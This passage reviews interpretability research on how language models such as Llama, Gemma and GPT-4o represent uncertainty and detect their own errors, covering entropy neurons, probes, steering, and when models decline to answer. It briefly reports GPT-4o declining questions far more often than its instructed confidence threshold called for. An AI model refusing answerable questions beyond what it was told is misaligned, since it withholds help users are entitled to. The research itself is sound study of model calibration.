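|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | C than A only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | B than A only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | both C and B than A | 102 | 934 |

Neither comparison uses group D, which probably contains more of the model's mistakes than group B does. The "pure incorrectness" features are therefore features of confident mistakes, not of mistakes in general.

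The strongest uncertainty features also separated the groups most clearly, with averages more than six standard deviations apart and hardly any overlap. No feature in the other two classes had averages as much as 0.8 standard deviations apart. In all three classes, the differences were largest in the last third of the layers.

### Suppressing each class

To find out what the features do, Patel and colleagues suppressed them at the last token of the prompt, testing up to five per layer from each class. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in layer 31, the last layer of Llama, lowered accuracy by 10.21 percentage points. The largest drop in Gemma was 8.70 points. The researchers call the uncertainty features functionally essential.

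They call the pure incorrectness features inert. Of the 137 they tested in Llama, 68% made almost no difference to accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of 195 features made no difference.

They first screened each confounded feature separately and kept those whose suppression reduced entropy without reducing accuracy. In Llama, 55 of the 102 passed. Suppressing all 55 together on the held-out questions raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing 55 random features, screened in the same way, gave an accuracy of 61.96% and an average entropy of 0.818. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.20 percentage points, or about 14 questions. Accuracy also rose slightly in all six tests in which they chose the features on one set of questions and suppressed them on another.

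Patel and colleagues describe the confounded features as detrimental to the model's output, but this fits only the ones that passed the screen. When they screened for lower entropy alone, 86 features passed, and suppressing these lowered accuracy by 10.78 points. The contrast with the "essential" uncertainty features is also uneven, because they judge the uncertainty class mainly by the features whose suppression does the most damage, and the confounded class by features selected because suppressing them does none. Of 160 uncertainty features tested in Llama, 63 passed the same screen, and suppressing those together lowered entropy by 0.38 with hardly any change in accuracy.

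The lower entropy is a doubtful improvement too. For any probability distribution, entropy in natural units limits how much probability can lie outside the top answer:

$$H \ge 2\ln 2\,(1 - p_{\max})$$

An entropy of 0.205 means that the model gives its top answer an average probability of at least 1 − 0.205/1.386, or about 85%. (If the published figures use base 2, the minimum is about 90%.) But the model is right on only 63% of the questions, so with the 55 features suppressed it is overconfident by at least 22 percentage points. The entropy before suppression, 0.824, doesn't imply any overconfidence. The features seem to have been keeping the model's confidence down, which is useful because it gets more than a third of the questions wrong.

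### Using the features to decline questions

Confounded features also predict mistakes better than the other classes do. Patel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just three of them, from layer 18 of Llama, and tested it on the held-out questions. Its AUROC was 0.787, meaning it had a 78.7% chance of scoring a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

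If Llama answers only when the classifier estimates at least a 60% chance that its answer will be right, it answers 53% of the questions and gets 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answers everything. But it also declines about 1,330 questions it would have answered correctly.

When Patel and colleagues instead gave the model a fifth option, "I don't know", it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% right. The fair comparison uses a lower threshold for the classifier, at which the model answers 90% and gets 66% right. The features do better than the model's own choice to decline, but by about 2 percentage points, much less than the gap between 64% and the earlier 81%.

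Plain output entropy (AUROC 0.805) predicts correctness slightly better than the three features, so declining the questions with the highest entropy should work about as well. The features' main advantage is that they are available about halfway through the network, before the model has computed its answer.

### Are there features for being wrong?

The pure incorrectness class is the weakest part of the argument. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy and included the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's 255 pure incorrectness features (about 19) and 16.4% of Gemma's stayed in the class. By contrast, 90.2% of Llama's confounded features kept their class. Most of the features that left the pure incorrectness class became confounded, because with more questions they also passed the comparison for uncertainty.

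This happens easily when a feature is called "pure" because it failed one of the tests. A feature with a p-value of 0.04 for correctness and 0.06 for uncertainty counts as purely about correctness, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same. Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter split isolates the cleanest cases, and that these are the features that had no effect when suppressed.

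A simpler explanation may be that these features did nothing because they were selected by chance. The Llama dictionaries contain about a million features in total (32 layers of 32,768), and Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing so many, which they acknowledge could affect their counts. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would have required a p-value below about 5 in 100 million.

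At a threshold of 0.05, a two-sided test passes about 2.5% of irrelevant features in the chosen direction. Among a million features, about 26,000 would pass, far more than were found, presumably because most features were inactive on nearly every question. But if as few as 10,000 were active often enough to test, chance alone would produce about 255. Features selected by chance should also have no effect when suppressed and predict almost nothing on new questions, and both are true of this class. Chance doesn't explain the largest uncertainty features, or the confounded ones that worked on held-out questions.

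Other research suggests that a model's activations contain little information about its mistakes beyond what its confidence already shows. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracts the model's confidence, and trains probes on the residual stream to predict the difference. Probes on the best layers explained only 6–7% of the variance in this difference, and the information was spread over many directions, so a single feature is unlikely to isolate it.

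This may be different for common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for correctness on 11 models. The probes clearly beat measures of output uncertainty on questions designed to elicit popular false beliefs, but only tied with them on ordinary questions. The probes read activations after an answer was already in the text, so they measure how a model evaluates a finished answer, which the next section covers.

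An earlier study, *SCIURus*, found in experiments on eight models that uncertainty arises in the same parts of a model that produce factual answers. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' results despite the apparent conflict, because one layer can contain separate features for both. The confounded features also form a substantial overlap, and they predict mistakes better than either "pure" class.

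### Neurons that set the model's confidence

Researchers already had good evidence that some model components change confidence without changing the answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a handful of "entropy neurons" in the final layer of GPT-2 and other models. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any particular token's score directly.

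They work through the last steps of the transformer. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size, and the unembedding matrix W then turns it into a score for each token. Leaving out a few learned constants,

$$\text{scores} = W\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{standard deviation}(x)}$$

The unembedding matrix maps a few directions in the residual stream, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, to almost zero. Entropy neurons write to these directions, which makes the residual stream vector longer. Normalisation then shrinks the rest of the vector, including the parts that determine the next-token scores.

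Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the matrix reads only the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, the normalisation here divides by the length of the vector. The vector (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), and the matrix gives the four options scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The top option then has a probability of 83%. If an entropy neuron adds 4 in the second dimension, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). All the scores are multiplied by 0.6. The top option's probability falls to 64% and the entropy rises from 0.60 to 1.01, but the order of the options stays the same.

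To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's predictions changed, with and without the normalisation factor fixed. Fixing the factor removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for random neurons.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 entirely and briefly retrained the model to work without it. The model became overconfident, and replacing the activations of three entropy neurons no longer had any effect. The neurons' loss of influence may not explain all of the overconfidence, because removing normalisation also affected other parts of the model.

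Stolfo and colleagues also examined when these neurons are active by giving GPT-2 Small 100-token passages of web text, each followed by an exact repeat. The model became much more confident during the repeat, and one entropy neuron became more active. Holding that neuron at its average activation from before the repeat reduced the entropy by up to 70%. So the neuron acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and limiting it when the model is confidently wrong.

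Here, this neuron is active when the model is unusually confident. It seems to respond to a signal that the text is repeating, so it can lower confidence without detecting uncertainty. It could still reasonably be labeled "uncertainty" based on its effect on the output.

Entropy neurons also affect how often a model copies from its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found these neurons in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model that Patel and colleagues used. They gave several models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked them to complete the same sentence. With the entropy neurons disabled, the models copied the false statement slightly more often. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after chat training, so these neurons don't explain why that training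 changes a model's confidence.

### What the late uncertainty features could be doing

An entropy neuron changes the model's confidence but has little effect on its answer. By contrast, suppressing the uncertainty feature in Llama's layer 31 made the model get many questions wrong that it had previously got right. This would be hard to explain if the feature only represented doubt.

A feature that passes the test for uncertainty might carry part of the answer. For example, a feature that adds some support for option B might be most active when B is one of several plausible options. It would pass the test, and suppressing it would make the model miss questions where it had correctly chosen B by a small margin. Such a feature affects the distribution over answers without representing how spread out that distribution is.

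*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) illustrates the same problem. Removing a direction associated with one type of failure on medical questions lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on 300 questions, while removing any one of ten random directions lowered it by at most 2.0 points. The paper concludes that the model may need this direction to reason correctly, or the direction may merely overlap with others that it needs, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

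The 55 confounded features behave more like entropy neurons, since suppressing them greatly changed the entropy but hardly changed accuracy. They might work the same way, by increasing the norm of the residual stream before the final normalisation. Researchers could check this by suppressing the features while holding the normalisation factor fixed. If the entropy then stays near 0.824, the features act mainly through the normalisation.

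### Which readings survive

The wording reading is the least plausible of the four here, because the model answers with a single option and has no chance to hedge. The topic reading remains possible, and Patel and colleagues accept that their uncertainty features may respond to a question's difficulty or subject. If Llama is worse at mathematics than at history, a feature for equations will be more active on uncertain answers and will also predict mistakes. Repeating the comparisons within each subject would show how much of the result this explains.

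The evidence that features represent the model's uncertainty is strongest for the 55 confounded features and the 63 uncertainty features that passed the screen. They vary with the model's entropy, and suppressing them changes that entropy. But they could be helping to produce the uncertainty instead of representing it.

These experiments do not support the monitoring reading. If that reading were correct, suppressing a feature should make the model decline less often without changing the entropy of its distribution over answers. Patel and colleagues measured how suppression affected accuracy and entropy, and under this reading entropy should not have changed.

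Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they declined in the second, even after allowing for each question's difficulty and content.

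They also built a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. All 50 were correct, so the direction shouldn't reflect a difference in accuracy. The model declined to answer less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

However, this direction may partly represent the choice to decline, because the fifth option also had more probability in the low-confidence answers (0.27 on average, compared with 0.12). The five options share a fixed total probability, so anything that makes the four answers less likely will tend to make declining more likely, even if the model isn't monitoring its confidence. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models used their confidence to follow the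 rule as the threshold changed.

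## Signals of the model's own errors, before and after it answers

A finished answer could give a model more to evaluate than the question alone. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their proposed answers were true and whether they would know the answer to a question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for the internal signal behind such judgements.

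### How a system can disagree with its own answer

The study uses a distinction that Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw developed in 2017 for human decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that selects a response also determines confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation of the response, so someone can press a key and immediately know it was wrong.

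Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.4, Canberra 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25, so it answers "Sydney". A second-order system then evaluates that answer, and might give Sydney 0.3 and Canberra 0.6. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recognition, since people can reject a wrong name even when they can't recall the right one.

They also argue that a purely first-order system can never conclude that it was wrong. That is true with two options, because the chosen one always has at least half the probability. With more options, the chosen one can have less than half. In the Sydney example, a first-order system could therefore correctly report that it is probably wrong, but it would have no better answer to offer.

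### The token after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, taking the most probable token at each step. They then showed the model each question with the answer it had given, followed by a new line and a request to say whether the answer was correct. They read the activations at the newline token, which they call PANL (post-answer newline). These activations can't depend on later tokens, so any evaluation at PANL happens before the model reads the request.

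Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had already found evidence that this position matters. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, they steered Gemma at PANL and changed the confidence it stated later, while steering at the next token had no effect. They also moved PANL activations between questions. Moving an activation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence by more than the disruption that any swap causes. None of the answers contained hedging words, so hedging in the wording can't explain these results.

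In the verification study, Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Psychologists summarise such results with a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{right answers confirmed}) - z(\text{wrong answers confirmed})$$

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a d′ of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. The rounded percentages give about 1.6, and the published value is 1.67.

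In a test of the first-order account, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted these verdicts no better than chance among wrong answers, but the model's stated confidence predicted them with an AUROC of 0.74. This is good evidence that the verdict depends on more than token probabilities. It is weaker evidence against first-order accounts in general, because token probabilities also depend on wording. For example, a model that is certain of an answer may still split its probability between "New York" and "New York City".

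When Kumaran and colleagues asked for a second answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. They attribute the gain to the evaluation at PANL. But the second answers often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed. The prompt for the second answer included the verdict, so the model could have been following the written "N".

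### Wrong answers from another source

Another experiment used foils, which are wrong answers that the model had not given. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible foil, an easy one on the same topic and one from an unrelated field. For the question "Who painted *Guernica*?", these might be Dalí, Rembrandt and photosynthesis. The prompt labeled each foil "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma accepted | d′ |
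|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma accepted wrong answers most often when they were its own. These are the wrong answers it assigned the highest probability, so they should be the hardest for it to reject even without a bias toward its own output.

A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on easy foils, with an AUROC of 0.84. So the signal at PANL seems to evaluate whatever answer is in the text, whether or not the model wrote it.

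### Probes for verification and correction

At layer 30, a probe on PANL predicted whether Gemma would confirm an answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of external measures, including stated confidence and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only at 0.46 with the answer's correctness. These results mostly show that Gemma's verdict is nearly determined before anyone asks for it, even when the verdict is wrong.

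Kumaran and colleagues trained another probe to predict whether a correction would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, it scored 0.614, while the external measures were at chance. With foils it scored between 0.81 and 0.86. However, Gemma had originally answered most of the foil questions correctly, so a successful correction often meant returning to its original answer. The higher scores could therefore reflect knowledge of the answer more than insight into errors.

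To separate the two, the researchers estimated how well Gemma knew each answer by sampling 20 responses and measuring the share that were correct. They trained a probe to predict this share and compared its weights with those of the verification probe. At layer 30 the two directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.014.

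Kumaran and colleagues conclude that error detection is independent of what the model knows, but orthogonal probes can still make similar predictions. If two coordinates of the activations nearly always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is orthogonal to one that reads only the second, yet their scores will be almost the same. In general, for weights $w_v$ and $w_k$ and activations with covariance matrix Σ,

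$$\text{covariance of the two scores} = w_v^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_k$$

This can be large even when $w_v^{\top} w_k$ is zero. In one example from the study, a verification probe trained on a different task (judging how two sentences are related) had a cosine of only 0.13 with the trivia probe but predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934.

A regression gives better evidence that the signals differ. Adding the verification probe's score to a regression that already included the knowledge estimate and the external measures raised the AUROC for predicting changed answers from 0.919 to 0.958.

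### Restoring one activation

The causal experiment used 1,000 questions. The researchers removed the answer by replacing its token embeddings with averages from other questions, then restored the original activation at one position and layer. In a separate test, they left the answer intact and replaced activations at chosen positions with an average.

| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
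| Answer removed | 0.09 |
| Answer removed, PANL restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Answer removed, token after PANL restored | no recovery at any layer |
| PANL averaged | changes by at most 0.06 |
| Last answer token averaged at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and PANL averaged at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring PANL recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity ((0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09)), so this activation is enough for Gemma to detect many of its errors. But averaging it alone had almost no effect, apparently because the last answer token carries the same information, so the activation isn't necessary.

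The experiment restored the whole activation, which may also contain the answer, so later layers could have evaluated the answer again instead of reading a stored judgement. The earlier swaps make this less likely, but they tested stated confidence, not error detection.

These results fit the monitoring interpretation better than those for Llama's uncertainty features, because later processing uses information about an answer's quality to reach a verdict. They don't show that Gemma would act on this information without being asked.

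### Forecasting an error from the prompt

Predicting an error before the model answers would let a developer look up the fact first or send the question to a better model. The features for unknown names crudely predict such errors. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, train a probe to estimate the probability of a wrong answer from the prompt alone.

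Earlier probes of this kind were trained on a single answer per question, labelled right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers 0.1. Its most probable answer is right, so the question is labelled "no error", even though a randomly sampled answer would be wrong 70% of the time. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers per question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong, which they call a soft target.

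The probe must also combine the activations $h_j$ of all the prompt's tokens. It learns a vector q that determines how much each token counts:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad \hat p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j + b\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and σ turns the final score into a probability. If a prompt had three tokens with $q \cdot h_j$ equal to 2, 0 and 0, the first would get 79% of the weight, compared with a third in a probe that averages all tokens.

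Soft targets gave the best average results among methods that use only the prompt, across five models with up to 9 billion parameters. On one set of short-answer questions, they raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B. The best methods that use the finished answer scored about 4% higher on average on these questions, and about 7% higher on questions that combine several facts. Much of the information about whether the model will be wrong is therefore available before it starts to answer.

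### A plan that could fail and an error to come

A signal of possible failure can be about something described in the text or about the model's own answer. If someone asks for a summary of a plan to cross a glacier in sandals, a feature for "things that could go wrong" should be active, but the summary will probably be fine. If someone asks for the product of two eight-digit numbers without intermediate steps, the text describes no danger, but the model will probably be wrong. Only a signal active in the second case would help predict the model's own error.

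Question difficulty makes these signals harder to interpret, because it is a property of the text that also predicts the model's errors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its errors beyond question difficulty. They trained probes to predict one model's mistakes from either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question.

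On ordinary test sets, probes usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly just as well from the other model's activations as from its own. The two models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so a probe could succeed by learning which questions are hard for models in general. On factual questions where only one model was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. Factual recall depends on what each model has learned, which can't be inferred from the question alone.

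*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama predicted its own. A forecast of a model's errors can therefore be accurate and useful while containing little that is specific to that model.

### Warning before a failure begins

Even a signal that tracks the model's own failure may come too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and continue until they reach the token limit. A signal that appears during the loop can detect the failure, but preventing it requires a signal before the loop starts.

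The usual AUROC doesn't separate these cases because it scores a response by its strongest alarm, regardless of when it occurs. A rule that gave an alarm only on the last token of a response that hit the limit, too late to warn anyone, had an AUROC of 0.999 on all three models tested.

De Negri and colleagues therefore marked the first token of each loop and set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a validation set would trigger an alarm. They then measured when the first alarm came. As a baseline, they used random alarms set to the same false-alarm rate.

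| Model | AUROC of probe | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe is good at detection but poor at giving warning, and its AUROC does not show this weakness. None of the simple rules based on the text or the model's confidence gave warning much more often than random alarms did. Confidence rises only after the text has started to repeat, much as it did in the entropy neuron experiment.

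On the Apertus test set, a false-alarm rate of 5.6% means about 200 false alarms, compared with 116 actual loops among roughly 3,650 responses. Of the loops the Llama probe flagged on new sources of prompts, it flagged only 20% before they began. Loops also tend to begin after a normal response would have ended, so the probes may partly be responding to length.

### Information the model does not use

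A probe plays no part in the model's computation, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, probes could predict Gemma's verdict from the token after PANL, but restoring that token had no effect.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) study written solutions to maths problems. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, yet when asked, the model rated its confidence in the wrong ones at 4.55 out of 5. Four attempts to use the signal to improve accuracy largely failed, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

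One of these failures suggests that the signal mainly reflects problem difficulty. When the model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The probe was much better at separating hard problems from easy ones than at separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

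The interventions are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, which suggests a general disruption of its computation. Subtracting the error direction in a 7B model raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, but those percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers. More fundamentally, a signal that something is wrong need not contain the right answer. Accuracy alone may also be the wrong test, both for this signal and for the incorrectness features that did nothing when suppressed, because a model could use such signals to check its work or decline to answer.

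Other attempts at correction have had similar results. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but steering 3,695 hazard features changed none of the model's outputs. The most successful method in the comparison still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics. Copying the average activation from wrong runs into 130 correct ones moved Llama's scores towards the wrong sign but changed no answers, so a count of changed answers would have missed the effect.

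Sometimes the information is lost only when the model turns its scores into an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "YES" to everything. The difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked valid cases above invalid ones 89% of the time. The threshold was in the wrong place, so moving it could recover the information without a probe.

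Research on when models decline to answer gives the best causal evidence that they act on their confidence. In the steering experiment described in the previous section, Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when Kumaran and colleagues steered it furthest toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they steered it furthest toward high confidence. They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from the option to decline to the four answers. The objection raised in the previous section also applies to the 67% figure, because Gemma declines exactly when the option to decline has more probability than any answer.

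Their experiment with stated thresholds avoids this problem by measuring GPT-4o's confidence before it had the option to decline. Both that earlier confidence and the threshold in the instructions strongly predicted whether it declined, with effects of similar size. GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. Even when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Because the researchers varied the threshold but not the confidence, the experiment shows that the threshold affects whether GPT-4o declines. The evidence that GPT-4o compares the threshold with its own confidence is still correlational.

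Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations contained information about correctness that affected whether it declined to answer, independently of its confidence. After they accounted for both the confidence implied by its probabilities and the confidence it stated, the remaining information predicted declining with an AUROC of 0.51, about chance. Gemma seems to decline when its confidence is low, and they found no sign that it also declines because it has detected that its answer would be wrong.

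## Hedged wording and the uncertainty behind it

Whether Gemma declined to answer tracked its confidence fairly closely, but the wording of an answer can be a less reliable sign of confidence. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the doubt expressed in a model's wording and the model's underlying uncertainty, and looked for a direction that controls the expressed doubt. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

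### Scoring and steering the wording

Verbal uncertainty is defined from the listener's side. Asked for the 29th largest city in England, someone who replies "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is less convincing than someone who replies "Bournemouth". If U is the answer, C the question and P the claim they make together,

$$VU(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

Llama 3.1 70B rates how decisive each answer sounds, from 0 to 1. In the examples in its prompt, an answer with "I think" gets 0.8, one with several hedges gets 0.6, and "I don't know" gets 0. The corresponding verbal uncertainties are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.

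To find the direction, Ji and colleagues told each model to hedge when unsure and picked out the questions with the most and least doubtful answers. They recorded the residual stream h at the last token of each question, before the answer began. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{doubtful}} - \bar h_{\text{confident}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{doubtful}} - \bar h_{\text{confident}} \rVert}$$

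If the averages of the two sets are (4, 6) and (1, 2), their difference is (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). This method needs no dictionary, so it avoids feature splitting and absorption. But like any contrastive selection, it picks up everything that differs between the two sets.

Steering adds α times the direction at every token, in layers from the middle of the network onwards. Positive values of α made answers express more doubt and negative values made them more assertive, in all three models and on all three datasets. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. A second direction, computed from how closely answers resembled a list of phrases such as "I simply don't know", had the same effect. The researchers added this second direction because a language model had both sorted the questions and scored the results.

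In one example, the model hedged about a fact it could state correctly. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, it correctly named the Harlem River. With α at 0.70, it answered that it was not certain about the third river, then named the Harlem anyway. At 1.4, it answered that it was unable to verify the name.

The change from hedging to declining may reflect how the researchers built the direction. For the later experiments, the doubtful set contained only samples with a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9. The heavily hedged answer in the judge's prompt scores only 0.4, so most of this set was probably refusals. The model also can't answer most of the questions in this set, so the two sets differ in the model's knowledge as well as its wording.

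The direction may also fail to distinguish what the model doesn't know from what nobody knows. Ji and colleagues compared answers with one list of phrases like "I don't know" and with another of phrases like "Nobody knows", and the two resulting directions were very similar in the middle and later layers. However, quiz questions nearly always have known answers, so the two lists were unlikely to produce different directions on this data.

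### Semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues measured the uncertainty behind a model's wording with semantic entropy ($H_{\text{sem}}$), which is higher when sampled answers disagree more in meaning. The model answers a question ten times with some randomness, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so differences in wording don't count. To calculate $H_{\text{sem}}$, they applied the formula for output entropy, with natural logarithms, to the share of answers in each group.

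When asked ten times when McDonald's sold a million burgers, the model declined four times, gave a date in 1954 or 1955 three times, and gave three other responses once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 1.42. It would be 0 if all ten responses agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. The grouping is imperfect because it treats 1954 and 1955 as the same answer. Separating them would raise the entropy to 1.61.

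Semantic entropy can also understate or overstate a model's uncertainty. It was 0 for a question about which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, because the model declined to answer all ten times. It was also 0 when the model was asked for a third divided by a half and repeatedly calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 instead. It was 1.83 for a question about the winner of the 2013 Grand National, because the published samples disagreed about details such as the jockey, although they all named the right horse.

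### How well the words match

For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The three smaller models averaged between 0.28 and 0.34, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.60. A correlation of 0.34 means one measure accounts for about 12% of the variance in the other.

Some of this mismatch comes from the measure. The model declined to answer 31% of PopQA questions every time. Those questions get the highest verbal uncertainty and a semantic entropy of 0, even though the model is behaving sensibly. On NQ-Open this happened on only 3% of questions, so it can't explain most of the mismatch there.

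The mismatch also helps predict hallucinations, which Ji and colleagues define as wrong answers that aren't refusals. When they gave both measures to a simple classifier, its AUROC averaged 0.72 across the nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.67 for either measure alone. Part of the gain comes from the definition, because it excludes refusals, which verbal uncertainty identifies.

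### Correcting the wording from outside

Ji and colleagues then steered the model on answers that their detector flagged, with a strength set by the gap between the two measures:

$$\alpha = \frac{H_{\text{sem}}}{\ln 10} - VU$$

They set negative values to 0 and capped large ones. A semantic entropy of 1.42 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.1 would give a strength of about 0.52. The table shows average percentages of all answers before and after the intervention. Before it, nearly all wrong answers sounded confident.

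| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged, after | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, and correct ones fell slightly. In Llama 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the reduction in confident wrong answers came from the models declining to answer instead of hedging.

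A control with random vectors weakens the result. On TriviaQA, steering Llama 8B with random vectors lowered confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and steering with the hedging direction lowered them to 19.0%. So about three quarters of the improvement there didn't depend on the direction. On the other two datasets, random vectors produced less than half of the improvement that the hedging direction did.

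The correlation between the two measures also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 8B, but the rule for α was designed to close the gap. The researchers did the monitoring from outside the model, measuring its uncertainty and adjusting its wording to match. The direction they adjusted is best described as a control for hedging and declining to answer. It is only loosely tied to the uncertainty that the wording suggests, and as the Manhattan example shows, it can produce doubt about something the model had answered correctly.

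The direction doesn't fit the simplest explanation based on wording either, that it responds to hedges already in the text, because the researchers found it before the model had written any. It may represent a tendency to hedge that the model computes from the question, partly using its stored knowledge. Sampling ten answers with and without steering would help test this. If the answers vary more in meaning under steering, the direction affects the uncertainty itself as well as the wording.

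### Hedges that do not report doubt

People often hedge when they have no doubt. An editor who knows that a date is wrong may write "You might want to check the date" to be polite. A scientist may write "These results suggest that smoking may increase the risk of lung cancer" because papers in the field are written that way. Someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened may write "The bridge may have opened in 1912", and only this third hedge expresses doubt. A network trained on all three kinds of sentence could use the same direction for "may" and "might" in all of them.

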